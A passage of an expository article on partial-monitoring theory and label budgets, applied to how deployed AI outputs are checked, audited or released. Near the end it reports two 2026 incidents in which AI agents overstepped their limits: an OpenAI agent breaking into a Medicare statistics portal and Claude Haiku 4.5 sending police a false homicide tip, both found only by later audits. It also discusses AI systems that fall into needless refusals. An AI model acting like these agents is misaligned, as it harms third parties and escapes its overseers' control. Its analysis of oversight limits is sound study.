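When asking costs 0.4, the filter has to choose between asking and one of the guesses, so the closer these two are in expected cost, the less extra it pays for a label. It asks about doubtful mail because asking is the best decision for that message, and it also learns from the answer. When asking costs 0.6, a label costs at least 0.1 more than the better guess, however close the two guesses are. The filter then always does worse on the message it asks about and can recover the extra cost only on later messages.

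The jump at 1/2 is less abrupt in practice than the theorem suggests, because a label priced slightly above 1/2 does harm only over a long horizon. The worst difference δ for the learner makes the loss from finding out equal to the loss from ignoring it, so that (c − 1/2)/δ² = δn. With constants set to 1, the regret there is (c − 1/2)^(1/3) · n^(2/3). For a million messages, this is about 4,600 at a price of 0.6 but only 1,000 at a price of 0.501, which is equal to √n. For a hundred million messages, the regret at a price of 0.501 is about 21,500, while √n is 10,000.

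The threshold of 1/2 assumes that both mistakes are equally bad. If delivering spam has loss a and discarding a legitimate message has loss b, the same argument gives a threshold of ab/(a + b), which is 0.91 when a = 1 and b = 10. The threshold is always below the smaller of the two losses. An AI system that must choose between answering and refusing is therefore in the hard class if a reviewer's time costs more than the loss from a needless refusal, even if a harmful answer would be catastrophic.

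The game is still easy only if the price is at most 1/2, even when there are more possible labels. If a thousand labels are equally likely, a guess is wrong 99.9% of the time, so asking at a price of 0.9 loses less than guessing. But in some mixes only two of the labels ever occur, each half the time. Either guess then loses 1/2 and asking loses 0.9, and the learner still has to find out which of the two is more common.

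### A fixed number of labels

Many projects have a budget for labels instead of a price for each one. In label-efficient prediction, a problem that Helmbold and Panizza proposed, the learner guesses first and may then ask for the true outcome, up to m times in n rounds. The labels add nothing to its loss. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2005), in *Minimizing regret with label-efficient prediction*, determined how low the regret can be for a given m. The textbook *Prediction Learning and Games*, by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, presents an algorithm that reaches this level and consists of little more than a biased coin:

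1. The learner draws one of its k actions with a probability proportional to the action's weight. All weights start at 1.
2. It tosses a coin that comes up heads with probability m/n.
3. On heads, it asks for the label and multiplies each action's weight by exp(−η × loss × n/m). On tails, it changes nothing.

A label reveals the outcome, so the learner can work out what every action would have lost, including those it did not play. The factor n/m is the importance weight for a label that arrives with probability m/n. The expected regret is at most

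(ln k)/η + ηn²/(2m)

and the best choice of η, √(2m ln k)/n, brings this down to

n · √(2 ln k / m)

No algorithm can do much better. With two actions, any learner has a regret of at least 0.14 · n/√m on some sequence of outcomes. The proof sets the share of one outcome to either 1/2 + ε or 1/2 − ε, with ε = 1/(4√m). With m labels, any learner has at least a 28% chance of choosing the worse action in any given round, and each such choice adds 2ε to its regret on average.

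For a million messages and two actions, the bounds are as follows:

| Labels (m) | Upper bound on regret | Upper bound per message | Lower bound on regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 117,700 | 0.118 | 14,000 |
| 1,000 | 37,200 | 0.037 | 4,400 |
| 10,000 | 11,800 | 0.012 | 1,400 |
| 100,000 | 3,700 | 0.004 | 440 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,200 | 0.001 | 140 |

The regret per message depends on the number of labels, not the number of messages, just as an opinion poll's margin of error depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the size of the country. A service that grows tenfold can keep the same error per message with the same 10,000 labels, although the total harm still grows tenfold. The number of actions also has little influence. With 10,000 labels, going from two actions to 1,000 raises the bound only about threefold, to 37,200.

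The textbook points out that the learner has to choose at random when to ask for a label. If it asked on a fixed schedule, an adversary could make the labelled messages look different from the others.

These bounds hold for the average over the coin tosses, and a guarantee for a single run is much weaker. If the learner asks slightly less often than m/n, it stays within its budget with probability 1 − δ, and in the same event its regret never exceeds

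2n√(ln k / m) + 6n√(ln(4k/δ) / m)

With 10,000 labels, two actions and δ = 1%, this comes to about 172,000, almost fifteen times the bound on the average. Part of that gap probably reflects the proof technique more than the algorithm's behaviour.

Two refinements are useful for deployed systems. A "lazy" version of the algorithm changes its action only when a label arrives, and has the same bound on expected regret as long as the outcomes do not react to the learner. Far fewer labels are enough if some action is nearly perfect. When the best action makes no mistakes at all, the regret falls roughly in proportion to 1/m instead of 1/√m.

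For the average regret to vanish as the number of rounds n grows, the number of labels only has to grow slightly faster than log n · log log n. With logarithms to base 2, that product is about 86 for a million rounds and about 147 for a billion. But a hundred labels still permit a large error, as the first row of the table indicates, so the result mostly describes what happens in the limit of large n.

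If each label also costs up to 1, the total regret is at most about m + n√(2 ln 2 / m). More labels raise the first term and lower the second, which is the trade-off behind the n^(2/3) rate of hard games. For n = 1,000,000 messages, the bound is lowest at about m = 7,000 labels.

A learner can use fewer labels by asking for them only when they are likely to matter. *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (2023) studies a learner that follows the advice of several predictors and asks for labels more often when they disagree. It asks often enough to keep the usual worst-case regret guarantee. If one predictor is clearly better than the rest, it needs only about √n labels over n rounds. In simulations with 225 predictors and 50,000 rounds, it collected only a small fraction of the labels, and its regret was slightly higher than that of a learner that saw them all.

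Another saving comes from asking before acting, so that the answer also settles the case at hand. *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (2024) assumes that each query reveals the best action for the current round in time to take it. For budgets of at least about √(n log n / 2), the regret is then at most

2 · min{ n√(2 ln k / m), n² ln k / m² }

With 10,000 queries in a million rounds, this bound is no better than the one in the table above. With 100,000 queries, the bound falls from 3,700 to about 140. In the rounds where it asks, the learner does better than any fixed action could, and these gains offset the losses from its guesses.

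### Labels that carry over to similar questions

In all these games a label informs the learner only about the overall mix. A person who answers a customer's question also provides the answer to every later question that means the same thing. Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification*, study how far a system can get with this. (Balagopalan and colleagues simulate a label game in which the learner likewise sees a context first.)

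The system receives each question as an embedding, a list of d numbers that a language model computes so that similar questions lie close together. The space of embeddings divides into k convex regions, one for each possible answer, and the system does not know where the borders are. For each question, it can either call an expert, who always gives the right answer, or guess and never find out whether it was right. The benchmark is an oracle that knows every answer and never pays for a call, so the full price of each call counts towards the regret.

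The most cautious of their three algorithms, the Conservative Hull-based Classifier, never answers incorrectly. For each answer the expert has given, it takes the questions that received that answer and forms their convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains them. The true region of questions with that answer is convex, so any question inside the hull must have the same answer. The algorithm answers questions that fall inside a hull and asks the expert about the rest.

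The case d = 1 shows why so few calls are needed. Suppose questions are points on a line and the answer changes from A to B at some unknown point. After t questions, the system is unsure about the gap between the last known A and the first known B, which on average will contain about 2/t of future questions, and about the two outer ends of the line, which will contain about 1/t each. The expected number of calls is then roughly the sum of 4/t over all n rounds, or 4 ln n, which is about 55 calls for a million questions. Réveillard and colleagues prove a general bound of 2k ln(n + 1) calls in one dimension. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on the order k log n, although the constants in the two bounds differ by a factor of more than 180.

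This is far below the √n regret that every non-trivial finite game requires in the worst case. The two results are consistent because the √n bound comes from outcomes that stay random even for someone who knows their frequencies, whereas here the question determines the answer. The result also depends on questions arriving independently from one distribution. An adversary who always placed the next question in the middle of the gap would force the system to pay for a call or risk a mistake nearly every time, and its regret would be linear.

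The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of dimensions d grows. The regret bound becomes (log n)^d up to a constant, which is informative only if n is exponentially large in d. One of the embeddings in the experiments has 4,096 dimensions, so the cautious algorithm would call the expert almost every time on that data.

The second algorithm, the Center-based Classifier, calls the expert until it has a good estimate of the centre of each answer's questions, then guesses the answer whose centre is nearest. If the questions form well-separated clusters and n is at most e^d, its regret is at most the cost of about 8.2 · (ln k + 1)/p calls plus 2(k + 1) wrong guesses, where p is the share of questions with the rarest answer. The third, the Generalized Hull-based Classifier, guesses an answer if the question's distance to that answer's hull is at most τ times its distance to any other hull. At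 τ = 0 it is the cautious algorithm, and at τ = 1 it stops calling the expert once it has seen an example of every answer.

In the main experiment, the system had to assign questions from the website Quora to 1,103 groups of questions that share an answer. It gained 1 point for a correct guess, lost 1 for asking a person, and lost 10 for a wrong guess. Compared with a correct guess, asking loses 2 points and a wrong guess loses 11, so asking is worthwhile for the current question alone if the chance of a wrong guess exceeds 2/11, or 18%. The Generalized Hull-based Classifier had the lowest regret, and its lead over the next best method, a perceptron that defers when its margin is small, widened over time. The Center-based Classifier's regret grew almost linearly. Its bound scales with (ln k)/p, which is about 7,700 for 1,103 equally common groups, and most groups had only a few questions.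 The largest embedding model, with 7 billion parameters, gave better results than two smaller ones.

The best-performing algorithm is the only one of the three without a regret bound. The comparison used the best of the tested values of τ, but a real system could not choose τ this way because it never learns which of its guesses were wrong. The experiment is still good evidence that using similarity between questions can greatly reduce human work, though the reduction in a new deployment is hard to predict.

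### An answer that cannot change the decision

The 18% rule is about the value of an answer for a single case. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, examine that value in general, for an AI model whose operators can consult a person before acting. They mainly argue that consulting a person may be worth nothing even when that person has a lot of knowledge the model lacks.

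Suppose that a model has a belief b about the true state, such as a 30% probability that a patient has a certain condition, and takes the action a with the highest expected reward. A radiologist's opinion h would change the belief to b_h. Shah and colleagues define boundary regret as what one would lose by sticking to a after hearing the opinion:

boundary regret = (best expected reward under b_h) − (expected reward of a under b_h)

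The expected value of consulting the person equals the expected boundary regret, and a computer has checked the proof in the Lean language. Before the radiologist gives an opinion, the possible updated beliefs average out to the current belief. Hearing the opinion and then taking action a anyway therefore has the same expected value as not asking, so all the gain comes from opinions that make another action better than a.

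Suppose a "yes" from the radiologist raises the probability from 30% to 70%, and a "no" lowers it to 10%. For the average to be 30%, "yes" must occur in a third of such cases. Only correct decisions earn a reward.

| Reward for correctly treating / correctly leaving alone | Treat if probability exceeds | Model's own decision | Opinion that changes it | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 1 | 50% | Leave alone | "Yes" | 0.13 |
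| 5 / 1 | 17% | Treat | "No" | 0.27 |
| 1 / 5 | 83% | Leave alone | None | 0 |

The radiologist is equally well informed in all three rows.

Shah and colleagues tested this on 500 chest X-rays with a standard classifier and five radiologists, using the same three sets of rewards. They looked at five conditions, giving 25 radiologist-condition pairs. With equal rewards, cases in which the radiologist improved the prediction more tended to have higher boundary regret. The correlation was positive in all 25 pairs and averaged 0.48. With a threshold of 83%, 18 of the 25 pairs had no boundary regret in any case. Even among the cases where the model and radiologist disagreed most, 97% had none.

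They then simulated a limited review budget. With equal rewards and enough time to review a tenth of the cases, choosing cases by expected boundary regret raised the average reward by 0.088, compared with 0.100 for perfect hindsight. Choosing the cases closest to the decision threshold gained 0.074, choosing those where the radiologist was likely to improve the prediction most gained 0.046, and choosing at random gained 0.039. With the 83% threshold, none of these methods gained more than about 0.003 at any budget. Choosing by expected boundary regret requires good estimates of both beliefs. In a simulation where the person's answer could never change the best action, shifting the estimated updated belief by 1 in log-odds, a moderate error, made 23% to 40% of cases look worth reviewing.

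The boundary in this theory has the same formula as the cell boundary in partial monitoring. Both separate the points where one action is best from the points where another is. In a cell diagram, a point is the mix of outcomes over a whole game. For Shah and colleagues, a point is a belief about one case, and consulting the person is not one of the actions.

In the spam game, if the filter assigns probability p to a message being spam, the true label has an expected boundary regret of min(p, 1 − p), because it changes the decision exactly when the filter's guess would have been wrong. Asking is the best action when this exceeds the label's cost c. Since min(p, 1 − p) is never more than 1/2, a label that costs more than 1/2 is never worth buying for the current message, and the game changes from easy to hard at the same threshold.

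But boundary regret for the current case would be a bad rule for a system that is still learning. A filter that followed it at a price of 0.6 would never ask, and its regret would grow linearly. A single label may also change no decision even when a thousand labels would. Shah and colleagues mention that one can extend the idea to sequences of questions by treating whole follow-up policies as the actions, if the set of policies is finite and fixed. An answer then has value if it could change what the system does later.

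### If the label is wrong

All of this work assumes that the paid label is correct, except the X-ray study, which uses the majority vote of the other radiologists as the truth. Mistakes at a known rate do limited damage. *Prediction, Learning, and Games* notes that most of its partial monitoring results extend to random feedback. If a person mislabels a share q of all messages, regardless of their type, any difference in the share of spam is multiplied by 1 − 2q in the person's labels. The filter then needs 1/(1 − 2q)² times as many labels, or 1.6 times as many for q = 10% and 25 times for q = 40%.

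The cautious hull algorithm is more fragile, because one wrong label can stretch a hull deep into another answer's region. The system queries the expert only about questions outside all hulls, so it will never query the expert again about the part the hull wrongly covers.

If nobody knows how often or in which direction the person errs, the outcome has to include both the report and the truth. The game has two columns in which the person says "spam", one where the message is spam and one where it is legitimate. Every action produces the same symbol in both, but delivering is worse than filing in the first and better in the second. The game is no longer globally observable, so it is hopeless at any price above zero. Suppose that 45% of the mail is spam, and the person reports all of it as spam along with a fifth of the legitimate messages. The person then reports 56% of the mail as spam, and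 a filter that treats the reports as correct will file everything. It loses 0.1 more per message than it would by delivering everything, or 100,000 more over a million messages, and more labels from the same person will not help.

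## Deployed decisions whose results are seen only if checked

After an AI system is deployed, nobody reviews most of its outputs. The simplest game that models this has two actions. The system can release an output, with a loss of 0 if the output is good and ℓ if it is bad, or check it, with a loss of 1 in either case. Checking reveals whether the output is bad while it can still be corrected.

| Action | Loss if good | Loss if bad | Symbol if good | Symbol if bad |
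|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 0 | ℓ | blank | blank |
| Check | 1 | 1 | "good" | "bad" |

Researchers call this game apple tasting. Grant and Leslie's *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) traces the name to a toy problem that Helmbold and colleagues introduced in 1992, in which someone in a packaging plant must learn to recognise rotten apples by sight but can check whether an apple is rotten only by tasting it.

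If a share p of the outputs is bad, releasing loses ℓp on average and checking loses 1, so the border between the two cells lies at p = 1/ℓ. If a bad output costs 10, for example, checking everything is better than releasing everything once more than 10% of outputs are bad. The loss of releasing minus the loss of checking is −1 for a good output and ℓ − 1 for a bad one. The learner can read this difference off the check alone, by scoring −1 for "good" and ℓ − 1 for "bad". Since checking is one of the two neighbours, the game is locally observable and therefore easy, with regret of order √n. (If ℓ is 1 or less, releasing is never worse and the game is trivial.)

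In the spam game, if the loss for requesting a label is too large, the game falls into the hard class. That can't happen here, because there is no other safe action that could make checking dominated. As long as the loss for a check is smaller than the loss for a bad output, checking is the best choice for some mix of outputs.

### How a learner gets stuck

A greedy learner can fail even in an easy game. Suppose that releasing a bad output incurs a loss of 10, checking any output incurs a loss of 1, and 20% of outputs are bad. Releasing then has an expected loss of 2 per output, so checking is better. The learner checks the first ten outputs and then takes whichever action looks better so far. Once fewer than 10% of the checked outputs have been bad, it releases the next one. Releasing produces only a blank, so the learner's estimate never changes and it releases every later output too.

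The probability that the first ten outputs are all good is 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. But a learner that is still checking after ten outputs can stop later. If exactly one of the first ten was bad, it checks the eleventh, and if that one is good, its estimate falls to 1 in 11 and it never checks again. Adding up all the ways to stop gives a 37% probability of stopping.

| Initial checks | Chance of ending up releasing everything | Average regret over a million outputs |
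|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37% | 375,000 |
| 50 | 5% | 53,000 |
| 100 | 0.6% | 6,400 |

The regret in every row grows in proportion to the number of outputs, so a longer trial period reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A trial also works less well when the decision is closer. If 11% of outputs are bad, the estimate still has a 14% chance of being below 10% after 1,000 initial checks.

A learner that makes the opposite mistake and overestimates the share of bad outputs keeps checking, and the results bring its estimate down. Optimism fails here, as it did for the price-setting shop. A cautious learner checks until it is confident that releasing is better, which keeps its regret to the √n rate of easy games. If checking is better, it keeps checking and incurs no regret.

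Even the cautious learner eventually stops, however, and if a software update then makes the outputs worse, it won't notice. A guarantee that covers such changes requires some checks at random for as long as the system runs. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, give an algorithm with this property. They count one mistake for each needless check and each bad output that slips through, which for regret is the same as ℓ = 2. The algorithm keeps exponential weights over N advisers and checks with probability

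(1 − η) × (weight of the advisers who recommend a check) + η, where η = √(ln N / 2n)

The algorithm's regret is at most 3√(n ln N). With n = 1,000,000 outputs and N = 2 advisers, "always check" and "always release", η is about 0.0006 and the bound is about 2,500. So even when all the weight is on releasing, the algorithm checks about 590 of the outputs.

### When only released items show their result

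In many decisions, only one of the possible actions reveals the outcome. A bank finds out whether a borrower repays only if it grants the loan. Raman and colleagues mention a court that keeps a person in prison because a model predicts they will commit another crime, so nobody learns whether the prediction was right.

| Action | Loss if good | Loss if bad | Symbol if good | Symbol if bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
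| Release | 0 | ℓ | "good" | "bad" |
| Withhold | 1 | 1 | blank | blank |

This game has the same losses as the previous one and is easy for the same reason, except that the learner now learns the difference in loss from the items it releases. The greedy learner can get stuck withholding. Suppose again that ℓ is 10, but only 5% of items are bad, so that releasing loses 0.5 on average and withholding loses 1. With a probability of 9%, at least two of the first ten releases turn out badly, and the learner then withholds every later item. An AI system that has become too ready to refuse requests is in this position, because refusing a request produces no evidence that the request was harmless. This error is probably also harder for the operator to notice than the opposite one, since needless refusals don't cause incidents.

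Statisticians call this structure the selective labels problem, in which past decisions determine which results are recorded. Suppose 1,000 cases look identical in the data, and a reviewer released 600 of them based on information missing from the data. Of those 600, 5% turned out badly, while 30% of the other 400 would have done so if released. A model fitted to the recorded results predicts a 5% failure rate for all such cases. Someone who relies on that prediction to release the other 400 would expect 20 failures but see 120.

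This is harder than apple tasting because the analyst did not choose which cases to release and can't repeat the choice. More records of the same kind do not help. The analyst needs some cases that the reviewer would have withheld but somebody released anyway, ideally at random, and such releases may be unacceptable in a court or a hospital.

### Using what the system knows about each case

So far the learner has treated all outputs alike. A real system can use the request and its own model's uncertainty to decide whether to have an output checked. Balagopalan and colleagues give algorithms for this situation that work with any prediction method that is good enough. Earlier algorithms either assumed a particular form of model, such as linear or logistic, or had to solve an optimisation problem with no known efficient solution in every round.

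Their approach reduces the game to regression. In each round:

1. A regression model predicts the probability of each outcome in the current context, based on all past contexts, actions and feedback symbols.
2. An exploration rule turns these predictions into a probability for each action.
3. The learner draws an action, sees the symbol and updates the regression model.

The regression model only has to predict the symbols that follow the actions the learner plays. It doesn't have to predict the outcomes themselves, which may be impossible if two outcomes look the same. Its total error over all rounds, E, is measured by the squared Hellinger distance between the predicted and true probabilities of the symbols. If the truth is one of N candidate models, a weighted average of the candidates keeps E below 2 ln(N/δ) with probability 1 − δ, however long the game lasts. For a thousand candidates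 and δ = 1%, this bound is about 23.

The regret is then at most

n · V + γ · E

where γ is a parameter that the learner sets. V bounds, in every round, the sum of two quantities. One is the expected loss of the chosen probabilities compared with the best action, according to the model's predictions. The other is a coverage term divided by γ, which is large if two possible states of the world differ in which action is better but produce nearly the same symbols under the chosen probabilities. A learner that never checks has infinite coverage, since it cannot see any difference at all.

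For hard games, Balagopalan and colleagues use ε-greedy exploration. The learner plays the action that looks best with probability 1 − ε and otherwise draws one of the k actions at random, including dominated ones. With the right ε, the regret is at most of order (n²k²β²E)^(1/3), which matches the n^(2/3) rate of hard games. Here β is the largest value of the function v that converts symbols into loss differences.

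For easy games, they use inverse gap weighting, a rule that Foster and Rakhlin analysed for bandits in 2020. Each action that does not look best gets the probability

1 / (k + κ × gap)

where the gap is its estimated extra loss and κ grows with √n. The action that looks best gets the rest. For apple tasting with ℓ = 2 and κ = √n, in a game with 12,648 rounds, the rule gives:

| Estimated chance that the output is bad | Extra loss from checking | Probability of a check | Expected cost of exploring |
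|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 45% | 0.1 | 7.5% | 0.0075 |
| 25% | 0.5 | 1.7% | 0.0086 |
| 0% | 1 | 0.9% | 0.0087 |

Exploring adds at most 1/κ to the expected loss in each round, because the probability of exploring falls as the gap rises. Over the whole game this adds up to at most √n, or about 112. The rule therefore checks mostly where checking adds only a little more loss than releasing. When checking looks better, the rule releases some outputs at random in the same way. In apple tasting the learner gets no information from these releases, though they add little loss.

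With m different symbols, the regret is at most of order mk√(nE). The difficult part of the proof is comparing two actions that are not neighbours, which the learner has to do through a chain of neighbours. Balagopalan and colleagues choose the chain so that the estimated loss falls at each step towards the action that looks best. Every action on the chain then has an estimated loss no higher than that of the first action, so inverse gap weighting plays it at least as often as the first.

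If the contexts come independently from one distribution, a variant of the method refits the regression model only about log n times, but this adds logarithmic factors to the regret. Refitting so rarely makes the variant practical with models that take a lot of computation to train.

The guarantees require that one of the candidate models is correct and that the game has no degenerate or duplicate actions. The losses must also be the same in every context, so a wrong answer about a film counts as much as a wrong answer about a drug dose. The paper lists this as a problem for future work.

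### Choosing between a cheap and an expensive model

Balagopalan and colleagues tested inverse gap weighting, but not the ε-greedy rule, on a service that uses two language models. The service always generates an answer with the cheap model, at negligible cost. It can release that answer, or call the expensive model at a cost of 1 and release that model's answer instead. The service learns whether the two answers agree only if it calls the expensive model.

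The experiment used 12,697 prompts from BoolQ, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions. Both models, the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and the larger Llama-2-13B-Chat, gave usable responses to 12,648 of them. For each prompt, the learner received 138 numbers: 10 measures of the smaller model's uncertainty, 64 summarising that model's internal state and 64 summarising the prompt. The researchers tested nine penalties for releasing a wrong answer, ranging from 1.8 to 3.3, and ran every method on 20 random orderings of the prompts for each penalty.

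They ran their method with a linear logistic model and with gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees and can learn non-linear patterns. They compared it with four alternatives:

- CBPSide, an older method for partial monitoring with contexts, which relies on confidence intervals around a linear logistic model.
- PG-TS, the method from *Apple Tasting Revisited*, which draws a plausible logistic model at random and acts on it.
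- Explore-then-commit, which calls the expensive model for an initial period, fits a predictor and never changes it again. They tried it with both kinds of predictor.
- A baseline that calls the expensive model at random, whatever the prompt.

Both versions of the new method had a lower average cost than CBPSide at every error cost. The version with gradient boosting also beat PG-TS, and it had the best trade-off between agreeing with the expensive model and calling it rarely. Explore-then-commit was competitive, although its regret grows like n^(2/3) in theory. The authors attribute this to the small data set and the many input variables. At this horizon, n^(2/3) is about 540 and √n is about 110, a fivefold difference that constant factors can easily outweigh.

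The result is reasonable evidence that a flexible predictor can save money in this kind of decision, but weak evidence about oversight of current systems. Both models are small and date from 2024 or earlier. The test also treats the expensive model as always correct and ignores the benchmark's own answers. When the models disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one is right, but the test always counts the cheap model as wrong. When both are wrong, they agree, and the test counts the answer as correct. The error costs are also low. With an error cost of 1.8, calling the expensive model is worthwhile for the current question only if the cheap model's answer is more likely wrong than right. This is very different from a setting where one bad output does as much harm as the cost of a thousand checks.

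The way the researchers tuned the methods may matter most. Each method had an exploration setting with five possible values. For each method and error cost, the researchers chose the value with the lowest total cost on the same 20 orderings they used for the comparison. They say this makes the comparisons exploratory. A deployed service could not tune itself this way, because it never sees its total cost.

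Their other experiment used the spam game, with artificial data. Each of 3,000 messages had ten random features, and a weighted average of the features determined its label without any noise. Asking for the label incurred a loss of between 0.1 and 0.45. The researchers kept this loss below 0.5 because asking is degenerate at 0.5 and their theory no longer applies. Inverse gap weighting beat CBPSide and explore-then-commit at every loss tested. It beat RandCBPSide, a randomised version of CBPSide, at some of them, and it needed less computation than RandCBPSide.

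### How many mistakes a hidden fault causes

Regression methods need a model of probabilities. Raman and colleagues instead study a learner that starts with a possibly infinite set of candidate rules, each of which classifies every possible output as needing a check or not. They measure the set's complexity by its Littlestone dimension L, the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best deterministic learner that sees every label.

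If no rule is perfect, the learner is compared with the best one, and its regret under apple tasting lies between √(Ln/8) and 3√(Ln ln n). For L = 1 and a million outputs, these bounds are about 350 and 11,200. Regret with full feedback is the same up to the logarithm, so hiding the results of released outputs increases regret only a little.

If one of the rules is perfect, the number of mistakes with full feedback and a finite L stays below a constant. Under apple tasting, it can be constant, of order √n or of order n, depending on the set of rules. Two examples from the paper, restated in terms of checks, explain the difference between the constant and √n. Suppose there are infinitely many kinds of output and all but one are bad. The learner checks everything until a check finds a good output, and releases that kind from then on, having made one mistake. Suppose instead that at most one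 kind is bad. With full feedback, the learner would release everything until the first failure and again make one mistake, but under apple tasting it never learns of the failure.

The adversary can use this by presenting, say, 1,000 kinds of output 1,000 times each. Checking each kind once wastes up to 1,000 checks, and skipping the wrong kind lets 1,000 bad outputs through. Over these n = 1,000,000 outputs, any learner makes at least about √n/8 = 125 mistakes on average in the worst case. A method from Helmbold and colleagues achieves 2√n = 2,000. It checks each output it predicts is good with probability 1/1,000, which wastes about 1,000 checks and lets the faulty kind through about 1,000 times on average before a check catches it. The difficult case for this type of oversight is therefore a system that is almost always right but has one specific fault.

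More generally, Helmbold and colleagues start from a learner that would make at most M₊ needless checks and miss at most M₋ bad outputs if it saw every label. They turn it into an apple-tasting learner that makes at most M₊ + 2√(nM₋) mistakes on average. A missed output adds more to this bound than a needless check because it can recur until a random check finds it. Raman and colleagues left open whether the learner needs randomness. Chase and Mehalel's *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024) proved that any set of rules learnable with full feedback is also learnable under apple tasting by a deterministic learner.

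In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026), the learner sees all n items in advance and chooses the order in which to decide on them. The paper's practical example is a company that reads all applications first and then decides, one by one, whom to interview. A team reviewing a backlog of logged outputs can work this way, but a live service has to take requests as they come.

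Letting the learner choose the order of the outputs can greatly reduce its mistakes. Suppose each output has a risk score, and those above some unknown cutoff are bad. If an adversary chooses the order, it can force a number of mistakes proportional to n. A learner that chooses the order itself can start with the highest score and work downwards. Its only mistake is the first check that finds a good output, because it can then release everything with a lower score. In general, when one rule is perfect, Devale and colleagues find four possible rates for the number of mistakes: constant, growing but no faster than log n, √n up to logarithmic factors, and n.

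But choosing the order does not help much with the single hidden fault. They show that with 1,000 copies of each of 1,000 kinds, even a learner that does so makes at least 666 mistakes on average. The kinds look alike until somebody checks them, so no order is better than another.

If the labels are fixed in advance, a simple procedure does nearly as well as possible. The learner checks a random sample of about √(dn) of the n items, fits a predictor to the results, and uses it to decide on the rest. Here d is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of items that the candidate rules can label in every possible way. The expected number of mistakes is at most 2√(dn) + 1. For a million items and d = 10, the learner would check about 3,200 items and make at most about 6,300 mistakes on average.

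### Without a check

All these guarantees depend on the check. Suppose the system can still hold back an output for a loss of 1, but nobody checks that output. Both actions now produce only blanks, so the game is not globally observable and is therefore hopeless.

The system cannot distinguish a world where 5% of outputs are bad from one where 15% are. With ℓ = 10, releasing an output loses 0.5 on average in the first world and 1.5 in the second, while holding it back loses 1 in both. By the two-world argument, the regret over a million outputs is at least 250,000 in one of these worlds, whatever the system does.

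The classification theorem also covers the cases in between, including audits that happen only after the output has done its damage:

| What the system can do | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Release, or check before release | Easy | The check is informative and sometimes the best action |
| Release, withhold, or release and audit afterwards | Hard | The audit is informative but dominated, because it adds a cost and prevents nothing |
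| Release or withhold, with no feedback | Hopeless | Nothing distinguishes good outputs from bad ones |
| Release only | Trivial | There is no alternative to regret |

Taking away the option of withholding turns a hopeless game into a trivial one, although the outputs do just as much harm as before.

Operators often rely on complaints instead of checks. If they know what share of bad outputs leads to a complaint, they can use the complaint rate to work out how many outputs are bad. If they don't, the game is as hopeless as with no feedback, because they can't tell a good output from a bad one that nobody reported. A complaint rate of 2% may mean that 2% of outputs are bad and all of them lead to complaints, or that 20% are bad and one in ten of those does. With ℓ = 10, the system should release everything in the first case and nothing in the second.

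### Results that arrive months later

In two incidents from 2026, feedback came late and only because somebody searched for it. In one, on 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. It emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, and the email went unnoticed for about a day and a half. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), Australia's prime minister called the direct implications minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and the government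 plans penalties for companies that do not report such incidents rapidly.

The other case is a false tip about an unsolved murder, which Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police on 18 July. The model's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions forbade destructive submissions but did not rule out filling in forms. The notification went to the police's spam folder, and Anthropic discovered the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). There was no complaint during those 72 days because nobody had read the message.

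Both cases belong in the hard row of the table because the company learned the result from a later audit. Two disclosed cases can't show how many similar actions remain undiscovered, for the same reason that a complaint rate can't.

Delay is a separate problem, because the partial monitoring protocol delivers each symbol before the next decision. If the outcomes follow a fixed distribution, a constant delay does not change a game's class, since a learner that checks until it is confident only has to keep checking for the length of the delay. But the delay can still dominate the total loss at realistic horizons. A service with 10,000 outputs a day and a delay of 72 days makes 720,000 decisions before it receives its first label. If its default action is worse than the alternative by 0.5 per output, it has lost 360,000 by then, compared with a √n term of 1,000 for a million outputs.

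## Learning a reward from comparisons

People often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to put a number on either. A learner that gets only such comparisons faces a dueling bandit problem. In each round it shows a user two options, possibly the same one twice, and finds out which the user liked better. Its reward is the average value of the two options, but it never sees this reward.

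Gajane and Urvoy (2015), in *Utlity-based Dueling Bandits as a Partial Monitoring Game*, wrote this problem as a pair of matrices. In the smallest version there are two options, A and B, and each is either good for the user, with a value of 1, or bad, with a value of 0. If the loss is 1 minus the average value, the game looks like this:

| Outcome | Loss: A twice | Loss: A and B | Loss: B twice | Symbol after A and B |
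|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both bad | 1 | 1 | 1 | tie |
| Only A good | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | "A better" |
| Only B good | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | "B better" |
| Both good | 0 | 0 | 0 | tie |

Showing the same option twice always produces a tie, so it gives no information. But the learner can show both options and score the feedback as 1 for "A better", −1 for "B better" and 0 for a tie. In every row, this score equals the loss of showing B twice minus the loss of showing A twice.

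As in the earlier comparison game, the learner cannot find out the level of the reward, because it sees a tie both when the two options are bad and when they are good. Suppose only A is good in 30% of rounds and only B is good in 10%. If both are bad in the other 60%, always showing A has an average loss of 0.7. If both are good in those rounds, the average loss is 0.1. The learner sees the same symbols in either case, so it can learn that A beats B by 0.2 but not whether A is usually good. This matters to anyone who wants to judge from the comparisons whether the system is good enough to use.

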